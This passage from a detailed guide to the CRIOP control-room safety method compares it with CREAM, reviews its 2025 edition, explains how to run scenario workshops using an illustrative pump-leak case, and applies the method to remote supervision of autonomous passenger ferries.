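| Work environment | Working conditions | CREAM covers physical conditions and interruptions; CRIOP adds the psychosocial environment |
| Emergency response | No separate condition | Overlaps with CREAM's adequacy of organisation |
| Interventions | No equivalent | Covers the correction of errors |
| No row | Adequacy of organisation | CRIOP's questions cover parts of it under other factors |

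Eight factors have a counterpart in CREAM, though the match for teamwork is loose. Six of the seven teamwork questions concern communication, and the other is about whether the people involved have trained for the task. A crew with excellent radios would do well on these questions even if its members didn't trust one another. The question about the psychosocial environment (64) might reveal this distrust, but only if the group takes that phrase to include colleagues.

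CREAM's "adequacy of organisation" covers roles and responsibilities, additional support, communication systems, the safety management system, and instructions for external activities. CRIOP has no row for it, but a group will touch on roles and support under emergency response and on communication equipment under teamwork. The scenario tables have no question about the safety management system. CRIOP's general analysis includes a checklist on job organisation, which reduces the gap for projects that carry out both the general and scenario analyses.

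The gap would matter in the separator case, where the obvious question is why nobody has repaired the unreliable sensor. None of the ten factors directly prompts the group to consider maintenance. CREAM's organisation heading could cover it, but according to Bedford and Bayley, the detailed version of CREAM applies that heading only to failures of planning and execution. That seems too narrow, because here a neglected repair affects how the operator interprets an alarm.

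The two factors that CRIOP adds, emergency response and interventions, suit its purpose. Emergency response is central to a method that began with crises on offshore platforms. The interventions factor covers how people recover from their mistakes, and the catalogue entry lists CREAM's failure to consider this as a disadvantage.

The two methods also use their lists differently. A CREAM analyst must choose a level for each condition, such as "supportive", "adequate", "tolerable" or "inappropriate" for the interface. Each level improves reliability, reduces it or has no significant effect. *Human Reliability Assessment method applied to investigate human factors in NDT* (2023), a study of how people read radiographs in the French nuclear sector, describes the next step in the basic version of CREAM. The analyst counts the conditions with each effect, and the counts determine a "control mode",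 which describes how much control the operator has over what to do next. Each mode has a range of error probabilities.

A CRIOP group has no such levels, but it can look more closely at timing because it considers the factors at each event, while the CREAM analyst rates the conditions once for the whole activity. The separator operator may have plenty of time when the first alarm sounds and almost none twenty minutes later, and a single rating for "available time" would hide that change.

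CREAM's scale also makes fewer distinctions than its labels suggest. Bedford and Bayley found that a crew whose collaboration is rated "efficient" always gets the same score as one rated "inefficient". They also concluded that the nine conditions distinguish failures of execution better than failures of interpretation, and called for more conditions to deal with interpretation. Their conclusion depends on numbers that Hollnagel offered as plausible rather than definitive. Still, CRIOP's factors are similar enough to CREAM's conditions that a group should not expect them to explain every misreading of a situation. Question 17 may help more with such misreadings than any factor question.

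### What changed in the 2025 edition

In the July 2025 edition, Johnsen and colleagues changed the labels much more than the questions. The headings now follow Endsley's levels, with "Perception" for observation, "Comprehension" for interpretation and "Projection of future" for planning. The wording of questions 1 to 35 is almost unchanged apart from a corrected verb in question 21. The catch-all questions still refer to "observation / identification" and "planning / decision making", and there is still no question 36. The new questions that SINTEF lists for the 2025 revision all belong to the general checklists.

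The 11 action questions follow the planning questions on a new page, with no heading or column titles. The instructions list only perception, comprehension and future state as topics, so a group could easily mistake the page for a stray continuation of the planning questions and skip it. The omission looks like an editing error, because the barrier analysis diagram still refers to detection, diagnosis, decision making and action. Restoring the heading in worksheets prepared from the 2025 edition would make the action questions harder to miss.

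The most visible new term is "error trap", which Johnsen and colleagues use for a specific situation or design flaw that makes human error more likely. A performance shaping factor is a broader condition. They class poor interface design as an error trap, operator fatigue as a factor, and confusing procedures as both, so the categories overlap. The group doesn't need to decide which category a problem belongs to, as long as it describes the problem precisely enough for somebody to fix it.

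The new term also affects what the group writes down. In the tables for perception, comprehension and projection, the comments column is now titled "Specific situations or design that increases possibility of errors". This helps by discouraging vague notes such as "could be better", but the title fits badly beside a question like "Who receives the information?" and leaves no obvious place to record what works well. A group that wants to learn how operators normally cope with an unreliable sensor should add a column for that.

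Johnsen and colleagues also added short prompts to three factor questions. In question 37, about training for the task, they tell the group to check for unfamiliar and unpredictable situations. They remind the group about complex procedures in question 44 and about multitasking as a source of errors in question 58. The pairing rule now has an example for interpretation, because the advice on training, procedures and time covers comprehension as well as decisions, but it still has no example for action.

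Fatigue is now an eleventh factor, but its only question, number 73, is whether anyone has assessed workload in relation to the tasks, their complexity, the time of day, the length of the work period and possible support. Workload and fatigue are related but different. An operator on a fourth consecutive night shift may have had nothing to do for hours and be barely awake. The group could truthfully answer yes to question 73 and learn nothing about that operator, so it should also ask how long the person has been on duty and how well they are likely to have slept. The factor list beside the planning questions omits fatigue, although a tired operator may well make bad decisions.

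### Problems with the questions

The answers do not add up to a score in either edition. A yes is good for question 2 (the operator can easily perceive the information) but bad for question 4 (the operator could misunderstand it). Other questions, such as where the information appears, have no good or bad answer. The tables have no weights, so a missing procedure counts no more or less than poor lighting. Johnsen and colleagues also do not say how bad an answer must be before the group records a weak point.

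Some questions can only honestly be answered "yes". "Is there a risk of making errors?" (49) is the clearest case, since nobody could claim that a control room has no such risk. Much the same applies to whether people could misunderstand a communication (55) and whether personal motivation can affect actions (34). The honest answer to the work environment questions is nearly always "no", because they are about whether the surroundings allow the operator to perform the task "in the best possible way", and hardly any workplace meets that standard. A facilitator can fix most of these questions by asking for an example. "Which error is most likely here, and what would cause it?" gives an experienced operator something specific to discuss.

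Other questions combine two things. Question 47 covers both whether the necessary information is available in time and whether it is understandable, so a "no" could point to a slow data link or a badly designed screen. The group should write down which problem it means, because each needs a different remedy.

The questions are also unevenly distributed. Observation has twice as many as interpretation, even though Johnsen and colleagues regard misunderstanding as a critical risk during interpretation. However, some observation questions are really about interpretation. Moving those on misunderstanding (question 4), contradictory sources (question 7) and rules about which source to trust (question 8) would give each function nine questions.

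Many questions also overlap. Time comes up in questions 9, 47, 61 and 72, training in 37 and 50, and workload in 62 and, since 2025, in 73. The repetition does little harm in discussion and may even help, since someone who had nothing to say about training the first time may remember something when it comes up again. It causes more trouble when the group ranks its findings, which the 2025 edition suggests doing by vote. If the group has recorded one unreliable sensor as an interface problem, a training problem and a time problem, the votes may be split three ways and the sensor may rank below a lesser fault that appears only once. The facilitator should merge such entries before anyone votes, and keep the question numbers beside each finding so that later readers can see how the group arrived at it.

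## How to run a CRIOP scenario analysis

In the July 2025 edition of CRIOP, Johnsen and colleagues divide the scenario analysis into five steps, from selecting a scenario to ranking the recommendations. The 2011 edition has almost the same sequence. The early choices matter most, because a session without operators, or with a scenario that nobody believes, will fail even if the questions are good.

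### Who takes part

Preparation starts with a half-day meeting between the human factors experts and the project management, who agree on the scope, the main problems, the documents they need and where a scenario would help. In the 2025 edition, Johnsen and colleagues recommend a group made up of a facilitator, a scribe, two or preferably three control room operators, an instrument engineer, a process engineer and a human factors expert from the company that runs or builds the centre. Training staff, safety staff and other specialists join for particular topics. There should be 8 to 12 people in the room.

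The operators and the instrument engineer matter most in the scenario analysis, because the operators know how people do the work and the instrument engineer knows which signals reach the screens and when. The operators should have different backgrounds, and at least one should be senior. If only one operator attends, the group mistakes that person's habits for everyone's. A disagreement between two operators about which reading they would trust counts as a finding.

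The facilitator can come from inside or outside the project. An insider knows the plant and costs less, but may feel pressure to play down findings, which can be expensive for the contractor who designed the room. Johnsen and colleagues prefer a neutral third party whom everyone trusts. They also want the parties to agree beforehand on how to record disagreements, including safety problems that a narrow scope would exclude. For a small modification, an inside facilitator is probably good enough, as long as they didn't design the displays.

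The most damaging mistake at this stage is to let designers answer the questions alone. The report then describes the control room as they intended it. They cite specifications, use the future tense ("the display will show the valve position"), and give no examples from anyone's shift. The list of participants may not reveal the problem, because it still includes an operator who attended only the first morning. The scribe should therefore note who gave each answer, and the facilitator should put each question to the operators first. Johnsen and colleagues advise the facilitator to draw out "second stories", detailed accounts of how operators interpret and solve problems on ordinary days.

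### How long it takes

The 2025 edition allows about four hours for the first scenario: one to adapt it, one to draw it, and two to identify weak points and make recommendations. Later scenarios take about half as long because the group knows the method by then and has already discussed many of the topics. Three scenarios therefore take eight hours, which is consistent with the estimate by Johnsen and colleagues of one to three scenarios in about one workday. They say the times may be as much as 50% shorter or 200% longer, so a difficult first scenario could take twelve hours. Their sample agenda for a four-day workshop sets aside more time, with two days for up to four scenarios and any unfinished checklists.

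Even the generous agenda doesn't leave enough time to ask every question. If a scenario has six operator actions and the group asks all 35 questions on the operator's thinking and actions at each, it has to answer 210 questions in two hours, which leaves about 34 seconds for each. The facilitator has to choose between more scenarios and deeper discussion. Several scenarios suit a familiar kind of control room, where the group can answer many questions quickly. For a new kind of system, two scenarios in a day are better than three. Rushing is easy to spot in the report because the first scenario has pages of findings and the last has a few lines, or because there are fewer comments after the observation questions.

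A full CRIOP study, including checklists, takes two to five days of meetings. Johnsen and colleagues estimate a total of 10 to 30 workdays, including preparation and the report. That figure can hardly include everyone's time, since ten people in a four-day workshop already use 40 workdays. Clients should budget separately for participants' hours, especially those of operators, because someone has to cover their shifts.

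The scenario analysis comes after the checklists so that the group already knows the project's problems. The team should also have finished a workload assessment, which places the operator's tasks along a timeline and estimates how demanding each period is. Without one, the group must rely on impressions to judge whether the operator has time to respond.

### Choosing a scenario that people believe

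A scenario can come from an incident at the same installation, an incident elsewhere, a list of defined hazards, or the group's imagination. An incident at the same installation has detailed records, and nobody can call it impossible, but it can narrow the discussion to what went wrong last time. An incident from elsewhere introduces new problems but must be adapted to the installation. An invented scenario can combine failures that have not yet occurred together, but it is the easiest to dismiss. The group can base an invented scenario on a HAZOP, a systematic study of how a process could deviate from its design. CRIOP is used to examine how well operators would cope if the barriers against a known hazard failed, not to find hazards that the HAZOP missed.

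In the 2025 edition, Johnsen and colleagues also allow a language model to suggest scenarios, if people review them. They report improved efficiency and quality of hazard analysis in pilot tests, but give no figures. A language model may help produce a long list quickly, but only people who know the installation can say which scenarios are possible there.

The 2025 edition has 13 criteria for scenarios. Eight apply to each scenario, and the other five make more sense for the set as a whole.

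| Criterion | What the group checks |
|---|---|
| **Each scenario** | |
| Failure of barriers | Several safety barriers fail |
| Feasibility | The process could physically behave this way |
| Acceptance | The participants agree that it is possible |
| Hazard potential | It could lead to a major accident or serious damage |
| Operator involvement and stress | It involves the control room operators and puts them under pressure |
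| Human error | The outcome depends on what the operators do |
| Specificity | It fits this installation |
| Complexity | Several things happen at once |
| **The set** | |
| Real situations | Some scenarios come from actual incidents |
| Different scenarios | They test different aspects of the control room |
| Width and depth | One involves many parties over time, and one examines a single function closely |
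| Resilience | The group discusses backups, flexibility and early warning of limits |
| Emergency preparedness | At least one continues until the emergency organisation takes over |

The 2011 edition by Johnsen and colleagues has the same list without resilience. It also gives more weight to real incidents, whereas the 2025 edition calls for some unprecedented scenarios as well. The criteria in both editions favour busy events, which is a drawback when the operator mostly watches a machine.

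Two of the criteria are in tension. The group must accept the scenario, but under the human error criterion the scenario should also "provoke" participants, so that they feel uncomfortable with the solutions they have chosen. If the facilitator pushes too hard, nobody believes the scenario, and participants argue about whether it could happen and spend little time on what the operator would do. They answer that an interlock would prevent the event or that the question does not apply, and the report lists few weak points. It helps to explain at the start that a scenario must be possible but need not be likely, and to have the group build the scenario itself, which both editions require even when the idea comes from a real accident.

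Johnsen and colleagues provide ready-made scenario outlines, including a gas leak, a blackout and a platform that suddenly tilts. The 2025 edition adds outlines for autonomous ferries. The group must add local equipment and further failures to these outlines. An unchanged outline is easy to recognise in a report because the actors have generic titles and none of the equipment has a local name.

### Adapting the pump scenario

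The worked example in both editions involves a leak of condensate, a light liquid that separates out of natural gas. Vibration causes a condensate pump to trip, or shut itself down. The operator reasonably switches to another pump, but maintenance workers have been working on a pressure safety valve, and the shifts have not communicated well. Condensate leaks from a blind flange, a plate that closes off an open pipe, and the operator misses information because the workload is high. The sequence closely resembles the start of the 1988 Piper Alpha disaster in the North Sea.

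The installation under analysis has no condensate pumps, so the group lists the main features of the original event and looks for local equipment that could produce the same pattern. Oil pumps replace the condensate pumps, an oil separator replaces the condensate separator, and the maintenance work is now on a manual valve. The vibration, the poor communication between shifts, the switch of pumps, the leak from a blind flange and the missed information all stay. Finally, the group draws a simple diagram of the equipment.

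An adaptation fails if the group keeps the original equipment but not the pattern of events. A scenario about a leaking oil pump with no maintenance work or shift change would seem closer to the original, but it would no longer show how an operator could cause a leak by doing something sensible.

### Drawing the STEP diagram

Hendrick and Benner developed STEP for investigating real accidents. The group first lists the actors down the left side of a large sheet of paper. An actor is a person or object that influences events by its own action, so a pump can be an actor. The group then writes each event on a separate sticky note, saying who did what and how, and places it in the actor's row at the right point in time. If nobody knows the exact time, the order of events is enough.

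With a few details filled in, the pump scenario gives a diagram like this:

| Actor | Day shift | Handover | Pump changeover | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maintenance crew | Removes a manual valve beside pump B and fits a blind flange | | | |
| Day operator | | Does not mention the unfinished job | | |
| Pump A | | | Trips because of vibration | |
| Night operator | | | Orders a switch to pump B | Misses the first sign of a leak |
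| Field operator | | | Starts pump B | |
| Blind flange | | | | Leaks oil |

Next, the group draws arrows from causes to effects. For each arrow, it asks whether the earlier event was sufficient to cause the later one. If not, the group looks for the other necessary events and connects those too.

The arrow from "pump A trips" to "night operator orders a switch to pump B" fails the test because the trip alone is not sufficient. An operator who knew about the missing valve would have left pump B alone, so the group needs a second arrow, from the handover. The arrow from "field operator starts pump B" to "blind flange leaks oil" also fails. A properly fitted flange would hold the pressure, so an event must be missing from the diagram. Perhaps the crew fitted the flange loosely, expecting that nobody would use the pump before they came back. With this event added, the group has a reason to ask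 how maintenance crews secure equipment between shifts.

The test also shows which arrows are misplaced. The operator's failure to notice the leak let it continue for longer but did not cause it, so the arrow should lead to a later event in which the leak grows.

Accident investigators can use evidence to settle whether one event caused another, but in an imagined scenario the test can only show whether the account is coherent. Groups in a hurry tend to skip the test and draw arrows in time order. The diagram in the report is then a single chain, with one arrow into each event and one out of it. Accidents that defeat several barriers rarely follow a single chain, so a reviewer who sees one should ask whether anyone carried out the test.

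### Asking the questions and changing the actions

The group now goes through the diagram from left to right and asks the questions at each event that involves a control room operator. When the night operator orders the switch, for example, the facilitator might ask how the night operator knows pump B is ready. If an operator in the group replies that the display shows the pump as available whether or not the valve is in place, the group has found a weak point.

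In the 2025 chapter on scenario analysis, Johnsen and colleagues encourage the group to let the discussion drift, because participants prompt one another and many findings have little to do with the scenario. But in the chapter on preparation, they tell the facilitator to keep the discussion to relevant topics when necessary. A facilitator can follow both pieces of advice by letting a digression run until somebody has described a specific problem, then having the scribe write it on a separate sheet and returning to the event.

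Before moving on from each operator action, the group considers what else the operator might have done that could lead to harm. In the pump scenario, the night operator might restart pump A, and the vibration could then damage a seal and cause a leak unrelated to the missing valve. Later, the operator might see the sign of a leak and assume that the pump changeover caused it. This error calls for a different remedy from missing the sign, because a clearer alarm does not help someone who has noticed the alarm but misinterpreted it.

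A longer example in the 2025 appendix shows why this step matters even when a scenario ends well. During a morning start-up, a detector finds gas in one area of a platform, and the crew repairs the leak. That evening, after a shift change, a field operator reports a big leak in a neighbouring area where no detector has sounded. The control room operator assumes it is the morning's leak and sends someone to check. Once the leak is confirmed, the control room closes a valve upstream and overrides the area's gas detectors to avoid an emergency shutdown. The operator also leaves possible ignition sources connected because the leak is shrinking. Nothing ignites. By asking how the same decisions could have caused harm, a group will see that a growing leak might no longer have triggered the shutdown with the detectors overridden. If the group examined only the events that occurred, it might record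 just the evening's delay.

CRIOP has no rule for how many alternatives to pursue. A reasonable limit is to pursue only those that an operator in the room can imagine choosing and that would change the outcome. If every weak point in a report lies on the path the group first drew, the group probably did not pursue any alternatives.

### The four weak points

Analysts should word each weak point so that it identifies something that can be changed. For example, they should write "the operator cannot check the permit in the time available" rather than "the operator forgets to check the permit". Under the 2025 edition, the documentation should include a copy of the diagram, a description of the operator's tasks, the weak points with any relevant question numbers, and the recommendations.

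Johnsen and colleagues give four sample weak points for the pump scenario, with recommendations and importance ratings, but do not assign them to functions of the Simple Model of Cognition or to performance shaping factors. The classification in the middle columns is one reasonable interpretation, with the numbers of the questions that would lead a group to each weak point.

| Weak point | Function | Main factor | Recommendation | Importance |
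|---|---|---|---|---|
| W1: Alarm texts are too general or too abbreviated | Observation (4) | Human-machine interface (47) | Reserve more space for alarm texts | High |
| W2: The control room cannot start the oil pump, so a field operator must help | Action (30) | Human-machine interface (46) | Let operators start the pump from the control room | High |
| W3: The changeover sets off many alarms, which hide any new one | Observation (2) | Human-machine interface (47), with workload (62) | Suppress unnecessary alarms | Medium |
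| W4: The operator has no time to look up the removed valve in the permit system | Interpretation (15) | Time available (61) | Use a permit system with linked locks, so that nobody can start the equipment until both components have passed a check | Low |

W4 fits better under interpretation than under planning because the operator has a false picture of pump B before choosing it. It could also go under planning, since the missing information leads to a bad decision. The category matters because a group that puts W4 under planning might recommend a rule about checking permits before a changeover, whereas under interpretation it is more likely to ask for a display that shows the pump as unavailable.

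The recommendations need checking before anyone acts on them. More space for alarm texts solves only half of W1, because a longer text can still be too general. Suppressing alarms, the recommendation for W3, can hide an important one. Johnsen and colleagues mention elsewhere in the 2025 edition that suppressed alerts delayed recognition of the Deepwater Horizon blowout, so the recommendation should name the alarms that must never be suppressed.

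W2 and W4 also affect each other. A field operator who starts pump B by hand might notice that a valve is missing. Starting the pump remotely from the control room is safer for the field operator but removes that chance. The remote start should therefore wait until the linked locks are in place, yet the sample table gives the remote start high importance and the locks low. The ratings are only illustrative, but a real group could easily make the same mistake by rating each finding separately.

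None of the four findings concerns communication between shifts, although it is one of the scenario's main features. The group can catch such gaps by checking, once the list is complete, that each feature it wrote down during adaptation has led to a weak point or a reason for not recording one. Here it would have returned to the teamwork questions and asked how the night shift learns about unfinished jobs.

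### Examining the barriers

A safety barrier is anything that prevents an unwanted event or limits the harm it does, such as a shutdown system, a fire wall or a check by a colleague. The 2025 edition uses a bow-tie diagram, with the weak point in the middle, the threats and their root causes on the left, and the consequences on the right. The group marks the existing and missing barriers on each side.

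For W4, one threat on the left of the diagram is that the night operator never hears about the removed valve. A possible root cause is that the handover routine does not cover open permits. The missing barriers include a handover list and the linked locks. On the right, starting pump B leads to an oil leak and perhaps a fire, and the barriers include leak detection, emergency shutdown, control of ignition sources and fire-fighting equipment. The group should then check whether one condition could defeat several barriers. If leak detection and manual shutdown both depend on an operator who is busy with forty changeover alarms, they offer less protection than two independent barriers would, even if the diagram shows them separately.

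Johnsen and colleagues suggest tracing root causes with either a fishbone diagram, which sorts possible causes into categories such as people and equipment, or a fault tree, which shows how causes combine to produce an event. A fishbone diagram is quicker and works well with a large group. A fault tree suits W4 better because the leak occurs only if someone starts pump B while the valve is out and the flange is not tight. The schedule in the 2025 edition has no separate time for barrier analysis, so groups may have to limit it to the most serious weak points.

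Barrier analysis goes wrong when the group counts every written procedure as a barrier. The report's diagram is then full, but nearly every barrier in it reads "operator follows procedure", and all of those barriers can fail at once if the operator is tired, badly informed or busy with something else.

### Ranking the recommendations

The group must decide which weak points matter most, and then which remedy for each is likely to work best. For the first decision, the 2025 edition offers a vote, a rating of high, medium or low, or an assessment of likelihood and severity. Voting is quick and lets everyone take part. In one version, each participant has five votes worth one to five points. But if only two of ten voters are operators, the people who would face the emergency control only a fifth of the points. The scribe can record the operators' votes separately, and the group should discuss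 any finding they rank much higher than everyone else does. Assessing likelihood and severity takes longer, but the group is less likely to overlook a rare problem with grave consequences.

For the choice of remedy, Johnsen and colleagues use the hierarchy of controls, a ranking of safety measures from most to least effective:

1. **Elimination** removes the hazard.
2. **Substitution** replaces it with something safer.
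3. **Engineering controls** reduce the risk through design, without relying on what people do.
4. **Administrative controls** change how people work, for example through procedures or training.
5. **Personal protective equipment** shields the person exposed.

Most of the sample recommendations are engineering controls. The linked locks are an engineering control within the permit system, which is an administrative control. Starting the pump remotely also removes the field operator from the danger area, which Johnsen and colleagues class as elimination, although the oil can still leak. The hierarchy barely distinguishes these four recommendations, but using it prompts the group to look for something better. For W4, the group could ask whether the design needs that manual valve at all, since without it there would be nothing for a crew to remove and no flange to leak.

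If nearly every recommendation in a report is "more training", the group has stayed near the bottom of the hierarchy. Training is easy to promise and implies no criticism of the designers, so a tired group will often agree on it. Johnsen and colleagues give this choice some support in the 2025 edition, where they note that weak points often serve to alert operators to possible problems and do not always require a design change. That may be true of a control room already in operation, where rebuilding is expensive. During design, the group should accept training as the main remedy only after writing down why the higher levels would not work. In W4, for example, an operator who has learned to check permits still cannot do so if there is no time.

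CRIOP has no procedure for weighing a recommendation against its cost. After the workshop, management turns the recommendations into an action plan with deadlines and the names of those responsible. One sample entry in the 2025 edition concerns a control centre that has no daylight and no budget to fix the problem. The action is to "discuss budget and possible mitigating actions". This doesn't meet Johnsen and colleagues' requirement that recommendations be specific, practical and measurable, because it doesn't define when the action is complete. The next CRIOP study should begin by checking what happened to the findings of the last one.

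### How well CRIOP works in practice

Most of the evidence on CRIOP comes from people who developed it or use it. After the method was revised in 2003 and 2004, the developers tried it on offshore projects including Snøhvit, Visund and Oseberg Feltsenter. According to the 2011 edition by Johnsen and colleagues, they discussed the users' experience with a team of experts and included the lessons in the method. In 2009, Aas, Johnsen and Skramstad published a conference paper whose title describes CRIOP as a methodology "that works in an industrial setting". Johnsen is also CRIOP's lead author, so the paper is not an independent evaluation.

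For the 2025 revision, Johnsen and colleagues combined a literature review, case studies, expert interviews and workshops. They call this action research, in which researchers and practitioners work on a practical problem together. They interviewed experts from oil companies, including Equinor and Aker BP, and from consultancies, design firms and research institutions. The workshops covered human factors in drilling and changes to CRIOP, and SINTEF also discussed the changes with Safetec, a consultancy.

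This work led to new questions in the 2025 edition. One is about operators who control several facilities, a topic Equinor raised, and another is about tracking the number of alarms over time, which followed criticism from the Norwegian regulator Havtil. The interviews and workshops are good evidence of what experienced users wanted from the method, but much weaker evidence that CRIOP prevents accidents, because experts' views on what a checklist needs do not show what happens in control rooms that have used it. The sources also overlap. Equinor helped to pay for the work, and the consultancies DNV and Vysus supplied both interviewees and people who co-wrote the new edition.

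Johnsen and colleagues support the participatory approach with a study of offshore supply vessels. Collisions and injuries had risen, and a crew member died in 2000. A working group of captains, managers and regulators then met regularly, and the accident figures improved. The result is encouraging for collaboration between operators and managers, but the group's work was ongoing, whereas a workshop lasts a few days. The group also began after a bad period, so the figures might have improved somewhat anyway.

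The Norwegian petroleum standards recommended CRIOP in 1997, yet Havtil still found serious deficiencies in alarm handling in 2022. This suggests that a recommended method and a list of weak points are not enough unless somebody acts on them. It doesn't prove that CRIOP fails, since some of those control rooms may never have had a study, or their owners may have ignored its findings.

It is unclear whether two groups would find the same weak points. Johnsen and colleagues say they developed and validated the 2025 edition through interviews, workshops and use on real projects, but they mention no trial in which separate groups analysed the same control room. There is reason to expect different results, because each group builds its own scenario, selects its own questions and follows its own digressions. The fixed wording of the questions should make the results more alike, though perhaps only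 for problems that any experienced operator would mention.

A client can roughly estimate how many weak points an analysis misses on one project by giving two groups the same scenario and equipment, with different operators and facilitators, and comparing their lists. Suppose one group finds 12 weak points, the other finds 10, and 6 appear on both lists. Together they have found 16, and either group alone would have missed at least a quarter of those. Biologists estimate animal populations from two overlapping samples by multiplying the sample sizes and dividing by the overlap. The same method gives 12 × 10 ÷ 6 = 20 weak points in all, of which about four remain undiscovered. This estimate is probably too low, because both groups tend to find the obvious problems and miss the obscure ones.

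## Applying the questions to remote supervision of autonomous ferries

In a traditional offshore control room, the operator can send a colleague to look at a leaking flange. An operator supervising ferries from a remote operation centre ashore may be hundreds of kilometres away and sees the vessel only through its cameras and sensors. The passengers may have no crew member aboard to help them. Since 2021, Norwegian researchers have been adapting CRIOP to this kind of work, mostly for centres that do not exist yet.

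### From the first proposal to MF Estelle

Hoem, Rødseth and Johnsen (2021), in *Adopting the CRIOP Framework as an Interdisciplinary Risk Analysis Method*, expected unmanned ships to remain under supervision from shore for the foreseeable future. They asked whether CRIOP could help to evaluate the control centres, and which scenarios this would require. They recommended describing the system's limits in "operational envelopes". For a ferry, an envelope might state how much wind, traffic or sensor loss the automation can handle before a person has to take over. A scenario group could then choose events near those limits, where it is least obvious who should act.

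*Human‑centred risk assessment for a land‑based control interface for an autonomous vessel* reports an early trial on milliAmpere2, an experimental passenger ferry for a city canal. Twelve people met online for two hours. They included mariners, the ferry's engineers and designers, and people who worked with automated vehicles on land. In their scenario, a partly submerged log blocks the ferry's path. The ferry stops, holds its position and notifies the operator ashore, who can then take control.

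To save time, the researchers merged the steps of the scenario analysis into one brainstorming session around a STEP diagram, using some of the questions from Hollnagel's Simple Model of Cognition. The group still found gaps that an earlier hazard analysis had missed. Nobody had written down what the remote operator was responsible for or when to step in. The project had no policy for alarms, and the message about the log appeared in a lower corner of the screen. The project also had no plan for picking up the passengers after the ferry stopped and anchored.

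The researchers concluded that the method could support design decisions but needed factors and checklists specific to autonomous ships. The participants considered the results valid, though they were judging their own work and four of them belonged to the design and engineering team. No participant was a remote ferry operator, because the job did not exist yet.

MF Estelle, which its researchers call the world's first commercial autonomous passenger ferry, started service in Stockholm in 2023 with an operator on board. The plan is to move supervision to a centre where fewer people look after several ferries, which would reduce costs. *Challenges and Opportunities in Remote Operations of Automated Passenger Ferries* (Park, Johnsen and colleagues, 2025) describes a CRIOP workshop on this centre. Estelle's operator took part and explained his concerns about the centre. The group used CRIOP's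 checklists and scenario analysis, and considered a fire on the ferry, a fire in the centre and a collision in heavy traffic.

The workshop found that the project needed a task analysis and that operators needed alarms and cameras to keep them aware of the situation. It also found that the centre needed good communication with passengers, emergency services and the vessel traffic service, which monitors shipping in busy waters, and that the three scenarios required a combination of robust design, training and organisational measures. Park and colleagues also discuss who the remote operators will be and how to manage passengers on a vessel without crew.

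These findings are much broader than those in CRIOP's sample report, which concern alarm texts and pump controls. A CRIOP team normally has a task analysis before it starts on scenarios, but here the need for one was a finding. Park, Alsos and colleagues (2025) explain in a companion paper, *Designing HMI for remote operation of urban autonomous ferries with CRIOP*, that the operator's undefined role had already made it hard to design Estelle's screens around the user. The milliAmpere2 group had found the same gap. A first CRIOP study of a new kind of centre may therefore mainly show whether the project is ready for a detailed one.

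A project team can check this before calling a workshop. In *Use of ANSI/HFES Human Readiness Level to Ensure Safety in Automation*, Johnsen and Aminoff (2024) assessed an autonomous ferry project on a nine-level scale of how ready a technology is for people to use. The project was already demonstrating its technology but had only partly met the first two levels. Its next step was to identify hazards with CRIOP as part of reaching the third level.

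Park and colleagues describe the Estelle workshop as the first use of CRIOP on a remote operation centre for autonomous ships. That is fair if the milliAmpere2 trial counts only as a test of one part of the method on a prototype screen. But CRIOP's lead author, Johnsen, co-wrote both the 2021 proposal and the Estelle papers, so much of the argument that the method suits such centres comes from people connected with it.

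### The ready-made ferry scenarios

Johnsen and colleagues outline seven scenarios for remotely controlled ferries in Appendix B of the July 2025 edition. The last column lists a suggested complication for each, because a CRIOP scenario should involve the failure of several barriers.

| Outline | What happens | A complication the group could add |
|---|---|---|
| B1: Fire | Sensors detect a fire, and the centre guides passengers and calls for help | Smoke blocks the cameras |
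| B2: Collision | A fast boat hits the ferry's stern | The operator is busy with another ferry |
| B3: Person overboard | Passengers throw lifebuoys while the centre calls rescuers | Nobody on board is able to help |
| B4: Evacuation | The centre tells passengers to use the life rafts and life jackets | Nobody can confirm that the ferry is empty |
| B5: Loss of stability | An overloaded ferry tilts, and passengers move to redistribute the weight | Too many passengers move to the same side |
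| B6: Medical emergency and vandalism | The centre handles one on each of two days | Both happen on the same crossing |
| B7: Lost connection | The ferry completes its crossing alone and waits at the dock | Another boat occupies the dock |

Without such additions, most of the outlines describe a successful response. In B7, for example, the ferry reaches the dock safely whatever the operator does, so the outline does not yet meet CRIOP's criterion that the outcome should depend on the operator. All seven descriptions concern a single ferry, although the main reason for building a centre is to supervise several. None includes the fire in the centre that the Estelle group considered, which could leave every ferry unsupervised at once.

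### Adapting the collision scenario

The worked example uses B2. Its outline begins with the impact, so the group has to start the story earlier to find out whether the operator could have prevented the collision. **All times, distances, speeds and answers in the example are illustrative.**

One operator supervises three ferries on a river, which is close to current practice for other ships. According to Workboat365's *Massterly Reaches Three-Vessel Remote Supervision Milestone*, Massterly received approval to supervise one vessel from shore in July 2025, moved to two per operator in October, and began a trial with three in February 2026.

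Ferry A is carrying 25 passengers and a host, who looks after them but has no controls. It travels at 3 metres per second. A motorboat 810 metres behind turns onto the same course at 12 metres per second, and its driver is not looking ahead. The gap closes at 9 metres per second, so the motorboat will hit the ferry after 90 seconds if nobody acts. For the first 30 seconds, the motorboat is in a blind spot, a problem mentioned in B2. Signals between the ferry and the centre take two seconds in each direction.

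This is the STEP diagram when the other two ferries need no attention, with illustrative times in seconds:

| Actor | 0 s | 30–32 s | 40–55 s | 62–70 s | 84–90 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ferry automation | Holds course | Detects the boat at 540 metres (30) and sends an alert, which appears at the centre (32) | Holds course | Receives the order and begins to turn (70) | Is clear of the boat's path (84) |
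| Remote operator | Watches three ferries | | Opens the rear camera (40) and watches the boat | Starts to take control (62) and orders a turn (68) | |
| Host on board | Helps a passenger | | Sees the boat and calls the centre (50) | Tells passengers to hold on | |
| Other traffic: motorboat | Turns towards the ferry | Keeps its course | Keeps its course | Keeps its course | Passes the ferry (90) |

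The ferry escapes with six seconds to spare. The group now asks the questions at each event that involves the operator.

### The alert appears

The first event is the alert, which arrives at 32 seconds. The table lists the questions with the most useful answers, numbered as in the July 2025 edition. They fall under the four functions of the Simple Model of Cognition.

| Function | Question | Illustrative answer |
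|---|---|---|
| Observation | 2. Can the operator easily perceive the information in all relevant contexts? | No. The alert makes the same sound as a routine arrival message |
| Observation | 4. Could the operator misunderstand it? | Yes. "Traffic astern" also appears whenever a boat overtakes safely |
| Observation | 7. Could other sources contradict it? | Yes. The map labels the boat "giving way", while the camera shows it heading straight for the ferry |
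| Interpretation | 14. Does the order of information matter? | Yes. The operator sees the reassuring label before opening the camera |
| Interpretation | 15. Does the operator have everything needed for a correct interpretation? | No. The alert does not show the time to impact |
| Planning | 20. Which decisions must the operator make? | Whether to leave the ferry to its automation or take control |
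| Planning | 23. Which wrong decisions could the operator make? | Stopping the ferry |
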